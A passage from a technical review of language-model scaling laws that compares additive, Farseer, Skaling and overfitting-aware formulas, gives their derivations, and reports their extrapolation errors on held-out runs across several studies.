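The outer exponent couples model size and data, but the formula has no separate constant for adjusting that coupling. The inner exponent on data is fixed at 1, and the one on size is the ratio α_N/α_D, about 0.74, so any change to the coupling also changes how fast the loss falls with size and with data.

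In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues give a more flexible version, [(N_c/N)^(α_N) + (D_c/D)^(α_D)]^β, which treats size and data alike and has a separate outer exponent. They did not use it because it needs an additional constant and cannot be expanded in whole powers of 1/D. They had argued, on speculative grounds, that the formula should have such an expansion.

The same paper also contains an additive formula, which later discussions of "Kaplan's coupling" tend to leave out. For models trained on ample data for a limited time, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

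L = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (S_c/S)^(α_S)

where S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size, and α_S is 0.76. They describe the fits as imperfect but compelling, with the worst misses early in training. In a single pass through the data, training longer and reading more data are the same thing, so this is the closer ancestor of the Chinchilla law. The coupled formula describes something else: how much a model overfits when it rereads a limited dataset until its test loss stops improving. Its success there says little about whether size and data interact when the model reads each token once.

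### Farseer: data constants that depend on model size

*Predictable Scale* begins with the curve for a single model size. At fixed N, the loss is well described by a power law in D plus a remainder, and the Farseer formula lets every part of that curve change with N:

L = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−A(N))

with

- U(N) = exp(a₃·N^γ + b₃)
- B(N) = exp(a₂·N^β + b₂)
- A(N) = exp(a₁·N^α + b₁)

This makes nine constants. (α, β and γ are powers of N inside the exponentials here, not the exponents of the additive form.) On the paper's main grid, whose training text was about 80% English web pages, the fit gave

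- U(N) = exp(−0.021·N^0.169 − 0.091)
- B(N) = exp(88.01·N^(−0.1) − 6.287)
- A(N) = exp(−0.124·N^0.123 + 0.424)

Larger models benefit more from additional data, even though the data exponent A falls from 0.42 at 200 million parameters to 0.21 at 6.4 billion, because their data term is much bigger. At 10 billion tokens, the data term is 0.058 bits per character (the paper's measure of loss) for the small model and 0.153 for the large one. Moving to 100 billion tokens lowers the small model's loss by 0.036 and the large model's by 0.058. The mixed derivative is negative here too.

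The formula has no separate floor. With a negative a₃ and a positive γ, U(N) tends to zero as the model grows.

More data always lowers the predicted loss, because ∂L/∂D = −A·B·D^(−A−1) and every factor after the minus sign is positive. The derivative with respect to N is too complicated for its sign to be obvious, but *Predictable Scale* checked it numerically and found it negative throughout the range of N and D it plotted. The form of the formula alone does not guarantee that the loss falls with N. In the example above, at 10 billion tokens, the data term rises by 0.095 between the small model and the large one, and the total falls only because U falls by 0.185.

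Nine constants with such tangled effects are difficult to fit together. The paper tried ordinary regression on all of them from more than 30,000 starting points, and the errors were about ten times higher than with the method it adopted, which works in three stages:

1. For each model size, regress ln Δ_D on ln D. The remainder U cancels in the difference, so the slope gives A and the intercept gives B for that size.
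2. Plot the values of A and B against N and look for a smooth function that describes each. The paper tried power laws, logarithms and combinations of them, kept the combination with the smallest error, and then refined the powers of N against all the differences at once.
3. Subtract the fitted data term from every measured loss, average what is left over D, and fit U(N) to the averages.

The second-stage search selected the exponentials in the formula, and no theory supports them. The winning combination had a relative error of 0.1125, only slightly lower than the 0.1148 of a version that described B with a power law. Two functions that fit almost equally well inside the grid can give different predictions beyond it.

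The first stage also restricts which data can be used, because it needs several budgets, a constant factor apart, for every model size. The original Chinchilla runs are not laid out that way, so Videau and colleagues fitted Farseer by direct regression in their comparisons. They also tried the original three-stage method, but its predictions were not significantly better in most tests.

### Skaling: one extra exponent

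The Skaling law adds a single constant to the additive form:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The formula becomes the Chinchilla law when k = 1, and the Kaplan form when E = 0, β = 1 and k = α_D. Videau and colleagues named it and studied its interaction, but Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) had already used it for ordinary training in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study of how a small model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues left all three exponents free and reported that this fitted and extrapolated significantly better than fixing k at 1, as Hoffmann and colleagues had, or β at 1, as Kaplan and colleagues had. They suggested that the way they scaled the learning rate with model size might be the reason, but as Videau and colleagues point out, they did not report a controlled comparison of the three versions.

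To find the sign of the interaction, write u = A/N^α + B/D^β, so that L = u^k + E. Then

∂L/∂N = k·u^(k−1)·∂u/∂N

Only u depends on D in this expression, since ∂u/∂N = −αA·N^(−α−1) contains no D. Differentiating with respect to D gives

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1)·u^(k−2)·(∂u/∂N)(∂u/∂D)

More parameters and more data both lower u, so the last two factors are negative and their product is positive. The power of u is also positive, so the whole expression has the same sign as k(k−1), which is negative when k is between 0 and 1, zero when k = 1, and positive when k is greater than 1.

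Model size and data interact because of the shape of the curve u^k, which for k below 1 is steep when u is small and flattens as u grows. With little data, u is large, so shrinking the parameter term A/N^α barely changes the loss. Adding data lowers u to where the curve is steeper, so the same reduction in the parameter term lowers the loss more.

This one constant also accounts for the two unequal cross-slopes that Videau and colleagues measured. Let w_D be the share of u that comes from the data term and w_N the share that comes from the parameter term. Then the formula implies

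γ_N = (1−k)·β·w_D and γ_D = (1−k)·α·w_N

On the Farseer grid, the fit gave k = 0.41, α = 0.32 and β = 0.39. With these values, the measured slopes of 0.13 and 0.07 require shares of 0.57 and 0.37. The shares add up to 0.94 instead of the expected 1, which is close for numbers that came from two separate procedures on the same runs.

The exponents α and β have different meanings here than in the additive form. With unlimited data the Skaling law becomes L = (A/N^α)^k + E, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−αk). On the Farseer grid αk is about 0.13, while the additive fit to the same runs gave an α of 0.27. Constants fitted with one formula therefore can't be used in the other.

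### Why not just add an interaction term

It might seem simpler to keep the Chinchilla law and add a term that contains both N and D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + G·N^(−μ)·D^(−ν) + E

The mixed derivative is now μν·G·N^(−μ−1)·D^(−ν−1). It has the observed negative sign only if G is negative. But the derivative with respect to model size is

∂L/∂N = −αA·N^(−α−1) − μG·N^(−μ−1)·D^(−ν)

and with a negative G the second term is positive, so it works against the first. If μ is smaller than α, the positive term shrinks more slowly as N grows and eventually wins. The predicted loss then turns upward at

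N* = [αA·D^ν/(μ|G|)]^(1/(α−μ))

The measured mixed derivative fell roughly as N^(−1.1), which implies that μ is about 0.1, well below typical values of α. With α = 0.34 and μ = ν = 0.1, every tenfold cut in data lowers N* by a factor of 2.6. The formula therefore predicts that large models do worse on small datasets, but only because its correction term is negative. A positive G would avoid the upturn, but extra data would then help small models more than large ones, which contradicts the measurements.

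Videau and colleagues conclude that no single product term can meet both requirements. This is slightly too strong, because if μ equals α, the loss falls with N whenever A is larger than |G|·D^(−ν), which can hold for all but very small datasets. However, the slow decay they measured rules this case out for their runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* considers the same extra term, finds that it needs a negative G, and adopts the Skaling law instead.

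In the Skaling law, the coupling multiplies the slope instead of adding to it. The derivative

∂L/∂N = −kαA·N^(−α−1)·u^(k−1)

is negative for every positive k, and data affect only its size. The same argument works for D. Skaling and the fitted Farseer formula are therefore both monotone, just like the Chinchilla law. They drop the assumption that size and data act independently but keep the assumption that more of either never raises the loss. If a larger model really does worse on the same data, these two formulas will miss it as surely as the additive form does.

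### Fitting the Skaling law

The Skaling law has six constants, few enough to fit directly. Hoffmann and colleagues fit the additive form by minimizing a Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs can't dominate the fit. Videau and colleagues followed the same method, with 2,000 restarts of the optimizer.

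The restarts were necessary because the constants compensate for one another, so very different sets of constants can produce almost the same surface. The floor, E, compensates the most, and it trades off against k, which is why the Skaling fit put E near zero on the Farseer grid.

One way around this is to remove the floor, E, from the fit. Videau and colleagues fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where E cancels. They used every pair in which one run had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and a lower loss. They then set E to the median gap between the measured losses and the rest of the fitted formula. This helped the additive form much more consistently than it helped Skaling. On the Farseer grid, it brought the additive form's average error on the largest held-out runs below Skaling's, but on Videau and colleagues' own grid, Skaling's error remained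 far lower. So some of the error that people attribute to the missing interaction comes from a badly estimated floor.

### Where the additive form does about as well

The fitted value of k varies a lot between sets of runs. The fits in this table come from Videau and colleagues, except for the OpenEuroLLM row. The floors are comparable only within a row, because the studies measured loss on different text and in different units.

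| Runs | k | Floor, Skaling law | Floor, additive form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues' own grid | 0.31 | 1.14 | 1.75 |
| Farseer grid | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| OpenEuroLLM | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Farseer-style grid trained on code | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Original Chinchilla runs | 0.77 | 1.85 | 1.91 |

When Videau and colleagues used only the lowest-compute runs along the edges of each grid, k was 0.45 on the Farseer grid, still 0.31 on their own grid, and 0.90 on code.

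The interaction is stronger the further k is from 1, because both cross-slopes are proportional to 1 − k. With the same exponents and the same balance between the two terms, an interaction at k = 0.77 is about 40% as strong as one at k = 0.41, and one at k = 0.90 is about a sixth as strong. The Skaling law's accuracy gain over the additive form shrinks as the interaction weakens. On the original Chinchilla runs, the Skaling law and the additive form both had an R² of 0.993, and their average errors inside the fitted range were 0.61% and 0.63%, respectively. On code, the Skaling law was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.24% against 0.28%.

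The Chinchilla data, which gave the field its additive formula, thus contain little sign of the interaction, so Hoffmann and colleagues had no strong reason to add a coupling. Their runs still depart from the additive form in some other way. Barkeshli and colleagues used the same data to train two flexible methods without a built-in scaling formula, a small neural network and a kernel regression, to predict the loss from N and D. They fitted each to 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits. Both methods had nearly half the squared error of the additive form on the test runs.

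Fitting a separate curve for each model size cut the squared error to about a sixth, but this is weaker evidence of interaction than it seems. Each curve has its own constant and coefficient as well as its own exponent. Some of the improvement must come from letting the loss depend on N at all, and an additive formula with a more flexible f(N) could capture that part. A cleaner comparison would give each size its own constant but make all sizes share one data curve, and then measure how much separate exponents improve the fit.

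It is not clear why k differs so much. The type of text may matter, but it is a poor explanation on its own, because 30% of the training data for Videau and colleagues' own grid was code and that grid has the lowest k. They suggest tuning as a cause. The best learning rate and batch size for a run depend on its size and length, and a grid with poorly chosen settings could hide part of the interaction. Their runs followed rules for adjusting both settings with N and D, whereas the Chinchilla runs followed a different recipe. The OpenEuroLLM result fits this explanation, since that study searched for the best settings at every point and found k = 0.41. However, it is only one study, and its models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

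## How the standard formulas do on larger held-out models

Coupled formulas describe the loss surface better inside the pilot range, but a laboratory wants to predict the loss of a model larger than any it has trained. Several groups have tested such predictions by training larger models, keeping them out of the fit, and comparing the predicted losses with the measured ones. In these tests, the groups trained the models for essentially one pass over the text.

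### A 25-billion-parameter test

*Predictable Scale* fitted its Farseer formula and the additive form to 21 model sizes between 201 million and 6.4 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. It then used both formulas to predict six further runs, the largest of which trained a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the additive form. Farseer's errors ranged from 0.26% to 0.72%, and its error on the largest model was 0.47%.

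Farseer's extrapolation error of 0.50 is 81% lower than the additive formula's 2.68. The paper's abstract calls this a 433% reduction, but 433% is how much larger the additive formula's error is than Farseer's.

The paper also describes the 25.1-billion-parameter model as more than an order of magnitude beyond the largest scale in the fit. That may be true of compute, but the model has only 3.9 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit. The size of this gap matters. In another of the paper's tests, Farseer's error on the 6.4-billion-parameter models was 0.60% when the largest pilots had 1.9 billion parameters, and 0.06% when they had 5.4 billion. Farseer's error on the 25.1-billion-parameter model also fell as larger pilots were added to the fit, while the additive form's error stayed high, which suggests that the additive form's problem is not just a lack of data.

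The 25.1-billion-parameter run was not a completely independent test, because *Predictable Scale* uses it to help justify leaving the embedding table out of its parameter counts. Counting the embeddings made the error on that run more than four times as large. A laboratory forecasting a model it has not yet trained would have to choose how to count parameters without such a result.

### Three directions of extrapolation

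Videau and colleagues tested the additive, Farseer and Skaling formulas on two grids, fitting all three with the same optimizer. On the Farseer grid they held out the three largest model sizes (4.5 to 6.4 billion parameters, 36 runs) and the three largest data budgets for every other size (66 runs). They set aside some of the remaining 302 runs to measure errors within the fitted range. To test extrapolation farther out, they used seven additional runs of models with 2.3 to 25 billion parameters, trained on 126 billion to 453 billion tokens.

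On Meta's own grid, 7 runs were held out to test extrapolation in model size and 33 to test extrapolation in data. The far test used three runs of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, each trained with about 10²² FLOPs, ten times the most used by any run on the grid. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors.

| Grid | Formula | Inside the range | Larger models | More data | Both (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
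| Farseer | Additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Farseer | Farseer | 1.73 | 2.37 | 4.13 | 2.43 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| Meta | Additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Meta | Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Meta | Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When only one resource goes beyond the pilots, the additive form's error stays within 2%, and Skaling's is two to three times smaller. On the far runs, the additive form's error is seven times Skaling's on Meta's grid, but the three formulas nearly tie on the Farseer grid. The additive form's R² inside the pilot range was 0.995 on the Farseer grid and 0.992 on Meta's, so it was almost no help in predicting that the far error would be twice as large on one grid as on the other.

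The near-tie also depends on how one fits the constants. Refitting to differences in loss, which cancels the floor, cut the additive form's far error on the Farseer grid to 0.79% and Skaling's only to 1.55%. But it raised the additive form's error on the held-out runs with more data from 1.98% to 2.61%. On Meta's grid, the additive form's error after the refit was 3.67% and Skaling's was 0.41%.

Ten runs are very few for this kind of comparison. Videau and colleagues report a spread for each error, such as 0.70 ± 0.39 for Skaling on Meta's far runs, but they get it by refitting the formula to five different selections of pilot runs and testing it on the same far runs each time. The spread therefore doesn't measure how much the result would change with three other large models, and one badly trained run out of three could move the average a lot.

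Large runs may also have sources of noise that small ones lack. *Predictable Scale* divided the work among processors differently for its 25.1-billion-parameter model than for its smaller models. It notes that such differences can add noise, and that a trustworthy test at 135 billion parameters would need several runs with different implementations. No far run on either grid could have used more than about 7 × 10²² FLOPs, while *Predictable Scale* puts state-of-the-art training runs above 10²⁵, at least 140 times as much.

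### Fitting only the cheapest runs

Most of the compute for a grid goes to large models on large budgets. Videau and colleagues therefore also fitted the formulas to an L-shaped set of runs, made up of small models on every budget and models of every size on small budgets. These runs took about a tenth of the compute of the full set of pilots on the Farseer grid and about a fifth on Meta's. The far errors, in percent, changed as follows.

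| Formula | Farseer grid, all pilots | Farseer grid, edges only | Meta's grid, all pilots | Meta's grid, edges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2.46 | 9.82 | 5.17 | 14.63 |
| Farseer | 2.43 | 2.37 | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Skaling | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

The four-run example from the discussion of interaction shows why the additive form does so badly here. The small model's loss was 3.02 on the small budget and 2.89 on the large one, and the large model's loss on the small budget was 2.46. These three runs are the edges. An additive formula that matches them must give the large model the same gain from extra data as the small one, 0.13, so it predicts 2.33 for the fourth run, the large model on the large budget. The Skaling constants behind the example give 2.23, so the prediction is 0.10 nats too high. That is four times the error of an additive fit to all four runs, which can spread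 the mismatch among them.

The same pattern appears at full scale in the constants fitted to Meta's grid. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, typical of the far runs, Skaling predicts a loss of 2.09 whether it is fitted to all the pilots or only to the edges. The additive form predicts 2.19 when fitted to all the pilots and 2.38 when fitted only to the edges. (The published constants are rounded, so the second decimal is uncertain.) The additive form's edge-only fit puts the irreducible loss at 2.16, which implies that no model of any size could do better. Real models of this size probably already do, since Skaling predicts 2.09 and its error on the far runs is only about 1%.

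Part of the 14.63% may come from the optimizer's settings. Videau and colleagues limited the additive form's constant A to at most 10,000, and in the edge-only fit to Meta's grid, A hit that limit in every refit. Skaling's A also hit its limit of 10 million. Neither result is necessarily the best its formula could do, and without a fit that lifts the limits, it isn't clear whether the errors would rise or fall.

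Skaling's result on the Farseer grid is odd in a different way, because its far error was lower with the edge runs alone (1.51%) than with all the pilots (2.31%). If a formula has the right shape, using ten times as much compute for pilots should not make its forecasts worse. Either the lower error is luck on seven runs, or Skaling's shape is also slightly wrong on this grid, and the additional runs pull its constants away from the values that suit larger models.

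### Why two groups disagree about Farseer

*Predictable Scale* reports an average error of 2.68% for the additive form on six runs, and Videau and colleagues report a similar 2.46% on seven, presumably mostly the same runs. Their figures for Farseer differ more, at 0.50% and 2.43% respectively.

The main difference is in how each group found Farseer's nine constants. *Predictable Scale* used its three-stage method, which had worked far better there than ordinary regression. Videau and colleagues used ordinary regression for all three formulas, so that differences in accuracy would reflect the formulas and not the way they were fitted. That is a sensible rule when regression finds good constants for every formula. For Farseer, several of their own results suggest that it did not:

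- Inside the range of the Farseer grid, the nine-constant formula had more than twice the error of the five-constant additive form, although a formula so flexible can come close to imitating the additive one.
- On Meta's grid, its error inside the range halved, from 1.66% to 0.82%, when the fit used only the edges. The runs that served to measure the error may differ between the two cases, but a good fit to the whole grid should not do that much worse in the interior than a fit that hardly saw it.
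- In a separate test on the Farseer grid, with the same optimizer but a different selection of pilots, its average error on the most expensive runs was only 0.80%.
- Its far error on the Farseer grid was 2.43 ± 1.93 over the five refits, against ± 0.19 for the additive form. The constants evidently landed in very different places from one refit to the next.

The published Farseer constants lie within the ranges that Videau and colleagues let their optimizer search, so it could have found a better solution.

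Videau and colleagues also excluded every model above 3.8 billion parameters from the pilots, so the 25.1-billion-parameter model was 6.6 times the largest pilot size instead of 3.9 times. *Predictable Scale* itself reports that Farseer's error depends heavily on how large the pilots are.

Videau and colleagues also tried the three-stage method. Its errors stayed within the spread of the ordinary fit in every test except the one with more data, where Farseer caught up with Skaling. But when the ordinary fit's error is 2.43 ± 1.93%, an error of 0.50% is also within the spread, so this result can't rule out the 0.50% in *Predictable Scale*. The random holdouts that Videau and colleagues used also leave gaps in the evenly spaced budgets that the method needs.

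Both sets of numbers can therefore be right. With a dense, regular grid of runs reaching 6.4 billion parameters and the fitting method designed for it, Farseer's prediction was within half a percent for a model four times larger. With fewer or less regularly spaced runs, its errors ranged from under 1% to more than 4%, and there was no way to know beforehand which to expect. Most laboratories have the second kind of data, so the disagreement is more a reason to doubt Farseer's practical usefulness than the shape of its curve.

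### Shorter steps on other data

*Scaling Laws for Code* also tests Farseer, but not independently, since it shares two authors with *Predictable Scale*. Its pilots trained models with 0.2 billion to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 billion to 128 billion tokens of code. The study then checked the formula on three runs with different ratios of parameters to tokens. Each used 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a little over twice the compute of the most compute-intensive pilot.

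| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Additive prediction | Farseer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 | 0.2657 (3.5% high) | 0.2593 (0.9% high) |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 | 0.2623 (3.4% high) | 0.2535 (0.1% low) |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 | 0.2629 (1.7% high) | 0.2558 (1.0% low) |

Only the model with 6.37 billion parameters is larger than the pilots, while the other two were trained on more data. The additive form predicted too high a loss for all three, as it did on Meta's grid. Both formulas correctly predicted the lowest loss for the run with 150 tokens per parameter, but wrongly predicted a lower loss for the run with 424 than for the run with 20. The measured losses of those two runs differ by only 0.7%, which is less than Farseer's error on either.

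When Videau and colleagues refitted the same 117 code pilots and held out only those at the top edge of the grid, the additive form's error was 0.93% on the largest models and 0.60% on the longest runs, compared with 0.67% and 0.26% for Skaling. These forecasts reach only one or two grid steps, so they are weak evidence of how either formula will behave further out.

The OpenEuroLLM test also extrapolates only a short distance, but its runs are unusually well tuned. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* fitted both formulas to five models of 48 million to 983 million parameters and predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a range of training budgets. The held-out RMSE was 0.0174 for the additive form and 0.0056 for Skaling. These errors are roughly 0.8% and 0.3% of the model's loss at 100 billion tokens, which is about 2.16 according to the Skaling fit. The additive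 form's error is close to the variation of 0.02 between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated. Skaling's error is about a third as large as the additive form's, which suggests that these runs are less noisy and that the additive form's error is not just chance.

The additive formula comes from the original Chinchilla measurements, and on those data it extrapolates to larger models as well as Farseer and Skaling do. When Videau and colleagues held out the 16.2-billion-parameter models, the errors were 1.16% for the additive form, 1.23% for Farseer and 1.28% for Skaling. These differences are far smaller than the spread between refits. On the longest held-out runs, which used 318 billion tokens, the errors were 0.63%, 1.12% and 0.51%, respectively. This agrees with the weak interaction they found in these data.

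Zhao and Ren tested a different pair of formulas on the same measurements, holding out the models above 4 billion parameters. The power law had an error of 1.34%, compared with 0.79% for the log-quadratic surface, which lets the slopes change with scale. Adding curvature therefore improved predictions on data where adding coupling barely helped. Still, an error of 1.34% is not a dramatic failure, and the parabolic shape that helps the surface at 16 billion parameters also makes it unsafe to extrapolate to much larger models.

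### Where a simple power law holds its own

The joint formulas so far each describe every combination of model size and data. A separate power law plus a constant can instead be fitted for each ratio of tokens to parameters, and these fits predicted the 112 runs of the Farseer grid that used the most compute to within 1% on average. Videau and colleagues predicted the same held-out runs with the joint formulas, fitting each formula once to all the remaining runs. The errors are in percent.

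| Formula | 1.8 to 7 tokens per parameter | 10 to 40 | 56 to 158 | All 14 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate power law for each ratio | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Additive | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Skaling | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The separate power laws beat the additive form at every range of ratios. Their lead over Skaling between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter is only 0.11 percentage points. Each law was fitted with much less information, since it used only its own group's data, but the 14 laws have 42 constants in total, three per group, while Skaling has six.

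*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Freiburg and its partners for comparing ways of fitting scaling laws, reports more mixed results. It has one part for language models and another for models that match images with text. The language-model part is based on more than 1,000 training runs of models with 16 million to 1 billion parameters. Repeating such runs for every method would take too much compute, so the benchmark uses a statistical model, trained on checkpoints from these runs, to estimate the loss for a given configuration. A method may use its budget on runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs and must then predict the best loss achievable with 20 times as much compute. The benchmark repeats each experiment with 10 random seeds.

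*ScAn-Bench* compared a plain power law in compute with the additive form. The additive form usually predicted the loss better across the different ways of choosing pilots, and *ScAn-Bench* attributes this to that form's floor and additional constants. The power law's predictions improved more steadily as the pilot budget grew. They were also more accurate on language models when the pilots came from CARBS, a search method that focuses on configurations that already look promising. No combination of formula and pilot selection was best everywhere.

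The power law predicted the best model size more reliably overall. On image-and-text models, the additive form failed because its calculation used 6ND for compute, which is wrong for models with two separate networks. On language models, both methods found the right size when the pilot runs covered a regular grid. The power law needs pilot runs that trace the best loss at each level of compute, and it did worse when the runs were random or narrowly concentrated.

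The benchmark did not include coupled formulas, so its results don't show how well they perform. The results also can't settle differences of a percent, because the stand-in for real training had a root-mean-square error of 0.27 on held-out language-model checkpoints, while the gaps between formulas in the other tests are mostly below 0.1. The finding that the method of choosing pilots can determine which formula performs best is more secure, because it doesn't depend on small differences in loss and it fits what happened when Videau and colleagues moved from full grids to edges.

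### Is "collapse" a fair word?

A percentage error is hard to judge without knowing how much improvement the formula had to predict. On Meta's grid, the loss calculated from the Skaling constants falls from about 2.57 for a model with 2 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens to 2.09 for one with 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, an improvement of 0.48 nats for 40 times the compute. The additive form predicts an improvement of about 0.36 nats when fitted to all the pilots and 0.26 when fitted only to the edges.

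By this measure, "collapse" is a fair description of the edge-only fits. They miss almost half of the improvement, and their loss floor is higher than losses that real models probably reach. The fit to the whole grid misses about a quarter. Its forecast is still roughly the right size, but the error is serious for anyone planning a training run, because a one percent difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. Elsewhere, including the code models, the OpenEuroLLM models and the original Chinchilla runs, the additive form misses by about 0.5% to 3.5%, so "collapse" is too strong.

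All of these figures are for a formula with a floor. Without one, the errors can be much larger, such as the 22% that Zhao and Ren found for a power law on the Pythia models. A power law with no floor predicts too low a loss at large scale, whereas the additive form predicted too high a loss on the code runs and, judging by its fitted constants, on Meta's far runs. A laboratory relying on the additive form in those cases would have underestimated its next model.

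Inside the Farseer grid, the additive form has its largest errors on lopsided runs, where the model has very little or very much data for its size. Among the held-out runs that used the most compute, though, its error was largest at balanced ratios (3.47%) and smaller for models with very little data (1.52%) or very much data (1.94%). The code runs follow the same pattern, with the smallest additive error at 424 tokens per parameter.

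The saddle pattern can account for both results. The additive form also errs in the corner of the saddle where model size and data are both large. A balanced recipe moves toward that corner as it scales up, so a laboratory can't avoid the error just by keeping model size and data in proportion.

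## Fixed data: when a larger model has a higher loss

The additive form, the Skaling law and the fitted Farseer formula all predict that a larger model does at least as well as a smaller one on the same data. This prediction can fail when models are trained many times over on a fixed set of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and chose the best learning rate and number of passes for each size. With otherwise standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters still had a higher loss than one with 600 million.

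### Unique tokens and tokens seen

When the amount of training text is fixed, a laboratory can raise the number of tokens processed, T, above the number of distinct tokens, D, by paying for more compute. The ratio T/D is the number of passes over the text, or epochs.

Overfitting gets worse when a model has many parameters for each distinct token, or sees each token many times. The model then lowers its training loss by memorizing details such as exact sentences and typing errors, which can worsen its predictions on unseen text.

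Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained eight models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same billion tokens of web text. Loss on unseen text was lowest after about 15 passes for the 127-million-parameter model and after about 4 for the 2-billion-parameter one. After 32 passes, the two largest models had a higher loss than after one pass. However, when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A laboratory that enlarges its dataset along with its models may therefore not see the problem.

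Those results concern the number of passes. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) covers model size, with 93 models trained on 100 million unique tokens. For a single pass over that much text, the additive form gives a compute-optimal size of about 7 million parameters. The loss was lowest at roughly 20 to 60 times that size, with a similar increase in passes, and rose beyond that. Even after one pass, with no repeated data, models with more than 2 billion parameters had a clearly higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion.

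### A formula with an overfitting term

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can represent this rise:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible answer the same probability. For a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens, it is ln V, or 10.37 nats for 32,000 tokens. The other eight constants come from the fit.

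The quantity h is the sum of three terms. The undercapacity term, a/N^α, shrinks as the model grows. The undertraining term, b/T^β, shrinks as the model processes more tokens, new or repeated. The overfitting term, c·N^γ/D^δ, shrinks with more unique data but grows with model size. The loss depends on h through the fraction h/(1 + h), which keeps it between E and L₀ for any h from zero to infinity.

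When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h. If the model also trains on its text only once and the overfitting term is negligible, the formula becomes the additive form, with A = (L₀ − E)·a and B = (L₀ − E)·b.

Bryant and Liu chose this shape by asking what the loss should do when a resource vanishes or grows without limit.

| Limit | Loss they expect | Additive form |
|---|---|---|
| N → 0 | L₀ | Infinite |
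| D → 0 | L₀ | Infinite |
| T → 0 | L₀ | Infinite, since T = D |
| N → ∞, with D and T fixed | L₀ | E + B/D^β |
| N and T → ∞, with D fixed | L₀ | Cannot express it, since T = D |
| N, D and T → ∞ together | E | E |

The additive form gives the wrong limits as parameters or data approach zero. With the published Chinchilla constants and unlimited data, it predicts a loss of 19.4 nats for a model with 10,000 parameters, although random guessing over the model's vocabulary gives only 10.37. This ceiling also matters for realistic pilots. The additive form predicts a loss of 3.35 for the smallest Chinchilla pilots, which corresponds to an h of about 0.24. Without the denominator 1 + h, the same h would give a loss of about 3.74, so the ceiling adds curvature at the small end of the pilot range.

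The two limits with infinite N and fixed D are more debatable. Under them, a model far too large for its data must do no better than random guessing. But Bryant and Liu define L as the lowest validation loss at any point in training, and even an enormous model might learn something useful before it starts to memorize. In the last limit, the loss approaches E only if D^δ grows faster than N^γ, since otherwise the overfitting term does not vanish.

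### The best model size for a fixed dataset

With unlimited T the undertraining term disappears, leaving

h = a·N^(−α) + c·N^γ·D^(−δ)

The loss rises whenever h rises, so the size that minimizes h also minimizes L. Differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives

αa·N^(−α−1) = γc·N^(γ−1)·D^(−δ)

and multiplying both sides by N^(α+1)·D^δ/(γc) gives the best size, N*:

N*^(α+γ) = αa·D^δ/(γc)

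For a fixed amount of unique data D, the loss is lowest at model size N*. Below N*, adding a parameter reduces the loss from undercapacity more than it increases the loss from overfitting. Above N*, the increase from overfitting is larger, so the total loss rises and the curve is U-shaped. N* grows as D^(δ/(α+γ)), so more unique data makes the best model size larger, and it also lowers the minimum loss.

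The constants that Bryant and Liu fitted to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues show the size of the effect. For unlimited T, they give these losses:

| Parameters | Loss, 100 million unique tokens | Loss, 1 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.64 | 4.60 |
| 100 million | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| 1 billion | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| 10 billion | 8.12 | 4.30 |

The best sizes are about 130 million and 700 million parameters. The smaller is close to the lower end of the range where Muennighoff and colleagues found their lowest losses, but the 10-billion row lies outside their grid and is only the formula's prediction.

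N* would be the same if T were fixed, because the undertraining term doesn't contain N. A fixed compute budget would give a smaller N*, because compute is proportional to N·T and a larger model therefore processes fewer tokens. As the budget grows, N* first rises as in the additive form, then levels off at the value above. After that, extra compute should go to more passes over the data rather than more parameters.

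The overfitting term also makes the effect of model size on loss depend on the amount of data. Its mixed derivative, −γδc·N^(γ−1)·D^(−δ−1), is negative, as in the measurements on the Farseer grid. With a positive coefficient, the derivative is negative because the term grows with N, but this growth also means that the predicted loss can rise with model size when the data is fixed.

### How the formula did on held-out runs

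Bryant and Liu ran four small studies with many passes:

- **MNIST:** simple networks with 13,000 to 74 million parameters, which learned to recognize handwritten digits from between 10 and 60,000 images.
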